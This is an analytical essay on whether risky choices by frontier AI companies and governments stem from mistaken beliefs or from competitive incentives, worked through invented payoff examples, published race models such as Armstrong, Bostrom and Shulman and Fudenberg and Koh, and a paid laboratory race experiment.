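# Incentives or Information: What Drives Risky Decisions by AI Companies and Governments

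## What the question is and what would answer it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models of their time. Their leaders decide when to train a new model, how long to test it and when to release it. Government officials decide whether to restrain these companies, subsidise them or leave them alone. Many of these decisions trade speed against safety, and people who worry about the outcome have proposed several remedies. One is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Another is to improve the judgement of the people in charge with better forecasts, better analysis and AI tools that help them reason.

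Whether better judgement would help depends on why leaders take risks. A chief executive might release a dangerous model because she thinks it is safe. She then faces an information constraint, meaning that she chooses the risky option because of false or missing beliefs and would choose otherwise if correctly informed. Or she might know the danger and release the model anyway, because a rival would otherwise take her customers or because her investors would replace her. This is an incentive constraint, where a correctly informed decision-maker still chooses the risky option because of what she or her organisation would gain or lose, so a better forecast would not change her decision.

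### Which constraint binds

Most leaders probably face some of both, so it is not enough to show that an obstacle exists. The question is whether it is the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would change the decision with everything else unchanged. The term comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments that face long lists of recommended reforms but have the political strength to carry out only a few. It gives each distortion in an economy a number, λ, for how much welfare would rise if the government eased that distortion slightly, leaving aside side effects on the others. It recommends starting with the largest λ, which need not belong to the largest distortion. For example, removing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in. Similarly, AI leaders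 may be badly wrong about something that does not affect their decisions.

Hausmann and colleagues also warn that one reform can make another problem worse. Cutting the tariff on a component can do harm if a tariff already protects the finished product, because cheaper components draw more production into an industry that was already too profitable. Better information could do harm in a similar way, because an accurate estimate of how close a rival is might make a company hurry.

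Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that the method behind the borrowed term seldom yields priorities in practice, because an analyst can show that almost any issue is a major constraint in some context. The same complaint applies to anyone who says that incentives, or information, are "the" problem in AI but can't say which decision would have gone differently if that problem were fixed.

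### An invented example

The numbers in this example are fictional and describe no real company. A company has no rivals. If it proceeds with a new model and nothing goes wrong, it gains 100. If it delays, it gains 60 and runs no risk. A disaster costs it 1,000. Where p is the chance that proceeding ends in disaster, proceeding is worth on average

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

At a chance of 1%, this comes to 89, which is more than 60, so the company proceeds. At 10% it comes to −10, so the company delays. The decision changes at about 3.6%. If the true chance is 10% and the directors believe it is 1%, an accurate forecast would lead them to delay instead of proceeding.

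Economists quantify such a forecast using the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose the directors think the 1% estimate has a 90% chance of being right and the 10% estimate has a 10% chance. Their average estimate is then 1.9%, and proceeding is worth 79.1. If they could find out which estimate was right before choosing, they would have a 90% chance of proceeding (worth 89) and a 10% chance of delaying (worth 60), which averages 86.1. Finding out is therefore worth 86.1 minus 79.1, or 7. For a single decision-maker, the value of information is zero if no possible answer would change the choice.

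Suppose the company now has a rival that will proceed whatever the company does. If no disaster occurs, delaying is worth only 5 to the company, because the rival takes the market, while proceeding is worth 50. The rival alone creates a probability q of disaster, and the company's entry adds one percentage point. If a disaster occurs, the company loses 1,000, whoever causes it.

- If q is 10%, delaying is worth 5 × 0.90 − 1,000 × 0.10 = −95.5, and proceeding is worth 50 × 0.89 − 1,000 × 0.11 = −65.5.
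- If q is 50%, delaying is worth 5 × 0.50 − 1,000 × 0.50 = −497.5, and proceeding is worth 50 × 0.49 − 1,000 × 0.51 = −485.5.

The company proceeds both times. Its directors may be horrified by the difference between 10% and 50%, but a forecast that tells them which it is has no value for this choice. (The choice flips only when q passes about 77%, where so little chance remains of collecting the prize that even one more point of risk is too much.)

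The amount of danger the company itself adds still matters. If its entry added five points instead of one, then at a q of 10% proceeding would be worth −107.5 and the company would delay. Arguments about AI races often quote the total risk, but the decision of a company with determined rivals depends mostly on the risk it adds.

An incentive constraint does not require a rival either. The company on its own might lose 100 in a disaster, instead of 1,000, because outsiders bear most of the damage. At a known 10% chance of disaster, proceeding is then worth 80 and delaying 60, so the company proceeds even though it knows the risk.

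### When both companies can choose

Assuming that a rival will proceed regardless is convenient but unrealistic. Suppose instead that the two companies are alike and each can choose whether to proceed or delay. If both delay, each gets 60. If only one proceeds, it earns what it would have earned alone. The table gives one company's average result for two levels of the danger created when a single company proceeds.

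| What the two companies do | Danger of 1% | Danger of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rival delays, company delays | 60 | 60 |
| Rival delays, company proceeds | 89 | −10 |
| Rival proceeds, company delays | −5.05 | −95.5 |
| Rival proceeds, company proceeds | 29 | −65.5 |

With a danger of 1%, each company does better by proceeding whatever the other does, so both end with 29 when they could have had 60 if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a danger of 10%, each company wants to delay if it expects its rival to delay, and to proceed if it expects its rival to proceed. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The gains and losses from each outcome are the same in both columns, so the difference in danger is enough to change the kind of game.

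Much of the published argument over AI races is about which column describes the world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy. It then rejects that case, arguing that racing increases several risks and that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is so dangerous that it is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. If either paper is right, a government that races because it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma is making a mistake that better analysis could correct.

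Correcting the mistake may still not change the decision. Suppose a company believes the danger is 1% when it is really 10%, and its rival is proceeding. If the company learns the true figure but the rival doesn't stop, the company still proceeds, because it values proceeding at −65.5 and delaying at −95.5. If the rival stops but the company still believes the danger is 1%, it also proceeds, because it values proceeding at 89 and delaying at 60. The company delays only if it learns the true figure and the rival stops, so someone who tried the remedies one at a time would conclude that neither works.

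Getting the rival to stop usually requires an agreement, and agreements face a further difficulty, the commitment problem, in which all parties would gain from an agreement but cannot trust one another to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the best-known statement of this idea. It asks why states fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Fearon separates three kinds of answer: leaders make errors, leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, or rational leaders weigh the costs and still fight. He finds two mechanisms convincing for the third kind. States have private information about their strength and resolve, with reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to make a believable promise to respect a deal.

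Scholars of war have since had a dispute similar to the one over AI. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observed that most formal work had concentrated on information, and objected that informational explanations account poorly for prolonged conflicts. Years of fighting should teach both sides a lot about each other, so a war that continues anyway suggests a cause other than missing information. The objection has some force for AI too, since a race that continued at full speed after the evidence of danger had become plain would suggest the same. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to states competing for superintelligence and gives the commitment problem more weight.

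### The case for information

The argument that better information would change decisions starts from what powerful people want. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI systems to take over, and that many of them underestimate the risk. Finnveden concludes that most of the takeover risk comes from "unforced errors". If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the matter, his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve.

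The writer presents this as his personal judgement. It concerns a world in which everyone's beliefs improve together, including those of rivals and voters, which is a much bigger intervention than briefing a single board. In the example above, both companies would move from the 1% column to the 10% column at once, and each would know that the other had reason to stop.

The argument also holds only if there are tools that can correct beliefs and leaders use them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes AI forecasting systems, automated fact-checking and AI assistants that could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving events. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes what some of these might look like, such as a search box that returns probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters, or a system that prepares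 a briefing with the relevant facts before each decision. Markets will eventually build many such tools, so the proposal is to develop them sooner, in time for the most important decisions.

Adoption is the less certain step, because a chief executive who would rather not know the answer can decline to ask. Finnveden thinks people often choose to learn the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough, but he grants that political and self-serving forces distort beliefs today and will not vanish on their own. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI does more of the work of building the tools, the difficulty will shift towards getting the right people to trust the right tools.

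The boldest claim about what informed leaders would do comes from a 2024 thought experiment about Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind. The head of DeepMind tells Alphabet's board that the next training run will probably produce AGI, that OpenAI is about to start its own, and that DeepMind's engineers give the new model an even chance of escaping their control. The directors believe all of this. If they go ahead, they have a 50% chance of owning the most powerful company ever, a 25% chance of a large catastrophe and a 25% chance of human extinction. The prediction is that they would stop, even if OpenAI carried on, because they would be risking their own lives. They might go on if they did not mind AI replacing humanity, were extraordinarily willing to take risks, or deceived themselves, but all of these are presented as unlikely. The general version of the claim covers only leaders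 who think disaster is nearly certain.

The scenario leaves out how much DeepMind would reduce the risk of extinction by stopping. If each company's run carries an independent 25% chance of extinction, DeepMind's run raises the total from 25% to almost 44%, and the directors have a strong reason to stop it. If both runs would fail for the same technical reason, stopping reduces the risk very little, and the directors still face the danger from OpenAI's run but give up their share of the gains if it succeeds. Even the scenario's advocate concedes that no real board will have such clear information. Directors will not know what is happening inside other companies, it will not be obvious when training becomes dangerous, and engineers' warnings may not reach the board. Someone who favours better tools can read these as problems to fix.

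Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* also accepts that local incentives sometimes prevent groups from reaching outcomes that would benefit everyone, and gives slowing AI development as an example. It therefore proposes coordination tools as well as epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true. The coordination tools are automated negotiators that search for deals acceptable to all sides, and systems that verify or even enforce treaties. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also distinguishes between cases where people misread the facts and cases where they know about a problem but fail to act or coordinate, and cites Fearon on war in a footnote.

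The two organisations differ over how much effort to put into this. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus on such applications now, while Qureshi wants a few hundred people. Qureshi answers three objections: that companies will build the tools anyway, that the work may speed up dangerous capabilities, and that people may misuse the results. Another possible objection is that some leaders already understand the danger and benefit from ignoring it. With such leaders, even a coordination tool helps only if they want an agreement.

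### The case for incentives

Many people who work on AI safety assume that the leading companies know they are in a dangerous race and continue anyway. If so, warning the companies about the danger won't help, and change has to come from outside, for instance from a coalition of governments whose rules alter what the companies stand to gain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, supports the economic part of this view by listing market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risk. Many possible harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to spend money preventing them. A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose market share to a less careful one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the rewards go disproportionately to whoever is first, and that investors want to see progress every quarter.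 When one company cuts its safety testing, the others feel pressure to follow, until all of them spend less on safety than they would like and none has gained an advantage.

These arguments are about what competition would lead a sensible company to do. They would hold even if its leaders had never thought about catastrophe, so they do not establish that leaders race knowingly. Establishing that requires evidence of what particular people believed when they made particular choices.

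The incentive view also involves beliefs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes developers and states that value safety but believe that going slower would put them at a disadvantage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may face a harder choice if they perceive others as not taking comparable measures. If a government races because it wrongly believes a rival is racing, its constraint is information, although its officials would describe it as competitive pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that competition does not always encourage risk, because legal liability, coordination and customers who want reliable systems can all make safety advantageous.

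### What would settle it

The direct test is to change decision-makers' beliefs while holding their payoffs fixed, or change their payoffs while holding their beliefs fixed, and see whether their choices change. Laboratory experiments can come close to this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, Fernández Domingos and Han kept the rules of a two-player race the same and varied how much private risk the players ran by developing unsafely.

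Outside the laboratory, beliefs and payoffs tend to change together. When an AI system causes serious damage, its makers learn something about the danger, but they also face regulators, lawyers and anxious customers. If the company then pauses, either could be the reason. Rivals hear about the damage too, so the company may be slowing down because it expects them to. It is also hard to know what leaders really think, because they have reasons to shade what they say. A founder may play the danger down to attract investors, or play it up to encourage rules that would burden competitors. Incentives can also shape beliefs themselves. People hold motivated beliefs partly because they are convenient or rewarding, and it is an open question whether a better forecast would change them. There are also only a handful of frontier AI companies to study, and nobody can rerun a board's decision with different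 information.

A weaker test is to compare leaders who face the same rivals but hold very different estimates of the danger. If a lack of information drives risky decisions, these leaders should behave differently. When a leader publicly and sincerely says the risk is high but proceeds anyway, her decision is hard to explain by ignorance of the danger, though she may still be wrong about her rivals.

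That last qualification matters because "information" covers several things that people on both sides treat as one. One is information about the danger, which Finnveden's estimate addresses: how likely a disaster is and how much of that likelihood a company's own conduct adds. In the invented example, this information settles the choice for a company on its own. It also turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it does not stop a company whose rival is already proceeding.

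Information about rivals' capabilities can make a company more cautious or less. The company that knows the danger is 10% proceeds because it thinks a rival is close behind. If it learns that the rival is years from building anything comparable, it waits, because proceeding is then worth −10 to it and waiting is worth 60. But a company that felt safely ahead has a new reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close. Rivals know this and may bluff, which is why Fearon pairs private information with the incentive to misrepresent it.

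Verification tools would supply information about whether rivals keep their promises. If the danger is 10%, the company in the table does better to delay when it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to hold back, so an inspector who raises that estimate from 20% to 40% changes the decision without changing any payoffs. If the danger is 1%, the company does better to proceed even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Inspection would then have to come with penalties, which change incentives. Even when the danger is 10%, what inspectors can find is limited, because a rival that is keeping its promise today and intends to go on keeping it may still have good reason to break it next year if it pulls ahead.

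## Race models: what changes when the players know more

The invented example gave each company two choices and fixed the payoffs by hand. Economists and political scientists have built fuller models of technology races, in which players decide how much safety to give up or how fast to develop. Some compare players who know a lot with players who know little. These models can show whether knowing a particular fact would change a player's choice, assuming the player reasons well and has the goals the modeller gives it.

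### When rivals know each other's strength

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

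Every team in this model knows exactly how much risk its safety level carries, so its constraint in dealing with the danger is incentives rather than a lack of information. However, a team may not know how capable it and its rivals are.

Suppose first that everyone's capability is public. The leading team is ahead of the next one by Δ and has chosen safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of slightly less than s − Δ. If the follower concedes instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The follower therefore concedes if

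s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If it chose 0.6 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4 and do better than the 0.3 it would get by conceding. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose total safety, because the follower would have to drop below 0.5 to overtake it and would do no better than by conceding.

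The leader's caution thus depends on the size of its lead, and teams that learn they are nearly level will both cut deeply into safety. To see what this does to the overall risk, take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give the following chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own
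- 33% if each team knows only its own capability
- 42% if both teams know both capabilities

A team that knows neither side's capability has little reason to cut corners, because doing so helps only if the two teams are very close, but adds risk every time the team wins. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble if it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is weaker still, so most winners are fairly careful. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, which are more common than races in which everyone is weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing.

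Even in their model, publishing capabilities does not always increase the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, that chance is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when the teams also know each other's. It is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows even its own capability. In 2013 the three researchers thought AI research was close to this state of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that compare their models on public tests are no longer in that position, so the relevant comparison is now between private and public knowledge.

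### When luck decides part of the race

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Their players are two states that race to build a dangerous military technology. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by d, then

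chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function. The number m is what they call decisiveness. At an m of 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, and 88% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader is certain to win and the rule of Armstrong and colleagues comes back.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that the outcome depends more on capability and less on luck. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

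Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. How much they cut depends on how much it improves their odds of winning. When tiny leads decide the race, giving up a little safety can turn a likely defeat into a certain victory. When luck matters more, the same sacrifice barely changes the odds, so close rivals quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to the growing role of luck. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capability keeps taking risks, and luck now sometimes lets it win.

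They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a field, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and high near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. Openness would then help at first and do harm later. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, which makes the advice difficult to follow. Leaders can also misjudge decisiveness. A government that believes exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress will think small leads matter more than they do, and will give up safety for little gain.

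Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical illustration is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then discovered in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. However, the United States kept building after it discovered its mistake and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the false belief explains the start of the build-up better than its scale. They pair this case with the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and led the United States to speed up its own delayed programme. They use one case for each combination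 of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. The cases illustrate how the mechanisms might work, but there are too few to test them.

### When companies know how dangerous the race is

The players in both of these models know the danger from the start, so the models can't show what would happen if it turned out greater than they thought. A model from September 2026 can help. After Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

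Each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, which stands for things like progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. If that company exceeds it, both companies face a hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time), and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

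A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. Suppose that both companies are exactly at the threshold, that they discount future profits at rate r, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If both develop at speed g, they stay at the threshold. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no risk, so for each unit of current profit, pacing is worth

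1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard acts like an extra discount on the future. Racing is then worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the two companies get from racing together. If g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, it equals 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If these are yearly rates, a hazard of 0.10 gives about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year. When the hazard is below this cutoff, the companies can't sustain joint pacing, because a company that races forever does at least as well as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does.

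A higher cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. Suppose the company is slightly ahead. If it slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α in growth and gets no benefit from restraint by its rival. It therefore gains by slowing down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.15, the two companies are in an assurance game.

The table shows the three regions at a discount rate of 0.25. The two middle columns give the value of each course per unit of current profit.

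| Hazard | Both pace forever | Both race forever | What Fudenberg and Koh's result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10.00 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 6.67 | 5.88 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 4.00 | Pacing only |

The result in the last row can fail if the companies are already far above the threshold, because safety can then take so long to catch up that the leader keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the hazard, but the regions also show what could happen if the companies corrected a mistaken belief about it. Suppose both companies believe the hazard is 0.05, and therefore race. If they both learn that it is actually 0.20, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own). Better information is enough to change what they do, without any change to their payoffs.

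If the true figure is 0.12, learning it makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because each company still needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. But a company that tries alone may lose little. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race after all, earns 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing at once. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit, but a chief executive with any other reason for caution might accept it.

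If the true hazard is 0.05, the companies race even with perfect forecasts, knowing that the chance of disaster is about 5% in the first year. Accurate information could even do harm. Two companies that paced because they wrongly believed the hazard was 0.20 would start racing once they learned the truth.

The hazard in this model depends only on the more capable company, so it also matters which company learns of the danger. If the laggard becomes convinced and slows down, the hazard stays the same. Warning the leader is more useful, but at a hazard of 0.12 even the leader would want to know what its rival intends to do.

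### When companies can hide their progress

A company can make progress internally long before it releases anything. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. In their model, two companies have been pacing, and each threatens to race if it catches the other racing. A company that cheats can race undetected for the length of the lag, which gives it a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. A longer lag increases that lead and makes cheating more tempting.

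With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.12, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 3.2 years under their formula. With a hazard of 0.105, only just above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about eight months. Companies can therefore tolerate more secrecy when they know the danger is severe, and can pace at a lower level of danger if they can see into each other's laboratories. Outside evaluators who track internal models and report on them would shorten the lag, but this would not help below the lower cutoff, where pacing fails at any lag.

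Hidden progress also weakens the result for high hazards. With any lag, Fudenberg and Koh find that a race between two level companies is an equilibrium, however large the hazard. If one company slows down while the other races, it only loses profit, because its rival keeps raising the frontier. In the version without a lag, they rule out such races by requiring each company's plan to make sense even after one of them has gained a lead. They do not apply this stricter test to the version with hidden progress.

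These results differ from those of *Racing to the precipice*, where knowing more about rivals usually raises the danger, because the timing of decisions is different. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level once, so a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how hard to compete. When companies can keep adjusting their speed, each can make its own restraint depend on what it sees the other do, and they can use this to enforce a truce.

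Being able to see a rival's actions also helps only up to a point. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies companies that can stop only permanently. The first company to stop is exposed until its rival notices, because the rival keeps advancing and the risk of disaster continues. If the rival takes long enough to notice, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If it notices quickly, both companies eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

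In the next version of the model, each company suspects its rival of being a type that will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both companies are in fact sensible. When it is moderate, the companies might stop at once or race forever. Better monitoring can backfire in the moderate case, because a company that expects to find out soon whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

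*Racing to Ruin* also shows why it is hard to infer what companies believe from what they do. When two companies can see each other perfectly, the furthest they will push the technology is exactly the point where a single company would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. An outsider who saw only how far they went therefore could not tell whether the cause was competition or a false belief.

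### Whether self-interest can favour a moratorium

Governments face a similar choice, with national survival at stake as well as profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

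A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and wins has none. Luck partly determines the winner, through the same kind of formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. The most important factor is the harm from losing control, C, which the paper measures against the value of winning safely. A C of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

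The paper's formulas give cutoffs for C of about 1.6 and 8.9 when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race and luck plays a small part (a decisiveness of 10). Both states race if C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If luck plays a larger part (a decisiveness of 5), the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

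The model also shows how learning about a capability gap could help or hurt. Suppose luck again plays a small part and one state learns that it is 0.2 ahead.

- If C is 5, the leader pauses whatever happens, and the laggard is then content to pause too. Knowing about the gap has solved the problem of trust.
- If C is 3, the leader still pauses, but the laggard races to take advantage of it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

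They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and point to expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government's own estimate of C has passed one of the cutoffs. The model also makes pausing look rather attractive, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the whole prize safely. A pause in this model is therefore closer to very careful development than to a ban. A state that expected a moratorium to postpone the prize indefinitely might find it less appealing.

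*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and want to survive. They argue that these same assumptions imply dangers that turn the race into an assurance game. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack data centres before the project finished. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a few people enough power to overturn a democracy. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because if spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.

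Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is low, and it depends on how much worse racing alone is than mutual restraint. Elsewhere they give an example in which a state goes ahead even though it knows the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. The United States would hold back only if someone persuaded it that China's chance was below 10%.

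Other models reach the opposite conclusion because they leave out the disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is immediate, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. Each state's payoff depends only on having high capability itself and a rival with low capability, so information about the danger is worthless to it. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about how governments behave.

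A state may also be unsure what its rival would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a state that is close to a decisive advantage. That state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate another state's sovereignty, but the other state does not, so the first needs a credible way to signal that it would not. The second state could not learn this from a forecast of AI accidents or an inspection of data centres.

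### What the models assume about the players

All of these results assume that players work out their best choice correctly, which experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can check. The results also depend on assumptions about who suffers from a disaster, what each side believes and who makes the decision.

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the end of both companies' profits, and they point out that companies which also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace. But companies may also bear less of the damage than the model assumes. Suppose the true hazard is 0.20, but only one disaster in three puts the companies out of business, while the others hurt the public and leave profits untouched. The companies then respond to a hazard of about 0.07, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.10, so they race. Because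 they already know the true hazard, a better forecast could not change their decision, though liability for the damage could. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when one state minds a disaster less than its rival does, the more careful state lowers its own safety level in response.

Most of the models also assume that both sides see the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to future work. But the heads of AI companies disagree about the danger. A chief executive who thinks it is negligible would behave much like the type of player in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops, and a rival who fears she is that type has less reason to stop first. Briefing one company in confidence would not remove that fear.

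Finally, the models treat each company or state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. One executive's prospects can cause the same problem in a company. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard grows as a company moves further above the threshold, patience favours pacing, because an impatient company gives less weight to the later years, when the danger is greatest.

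Keep g, α and β as before, and suppose that the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by 0.025 for every year of racing. For companies with a discount rate of 0.25, this is as bad as a constant hazard of about 0.11, so pacing is possible. Suppose also that each chief executive faces a yearly hazard of 0.25 of losing her job, and cares about profits only while she holds it. Her discount rate is then 0.5, and the same danger is only as bad as a constant hazard of about 0.06. Two such executives would race, even though owners with the same information could have sustained a slower pace.

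## Experiments with races and shared disasters

Several researchers have paid people to play simplified technology races or games in which a whole group faces a disaster, and have compared the players' choices with what theory predicts.

### A race with a known danger

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paid online volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a race against the other's. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

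Players also earned points in each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, she earned 2 points for choosing Unsafe and 0.6 for choosing Safe.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players had to pass a test on the rules and saw their current risk on the screen in every round, so they did not need a better forecast of it.

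Under the paper's formulas, two players who always choose Safe earn an average of 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn an average of about 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, would influence her choices. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and their measured taste for risk did not predict their choices.

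The researchers added the 10% group later because players were not behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The adjustment matters because about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups.

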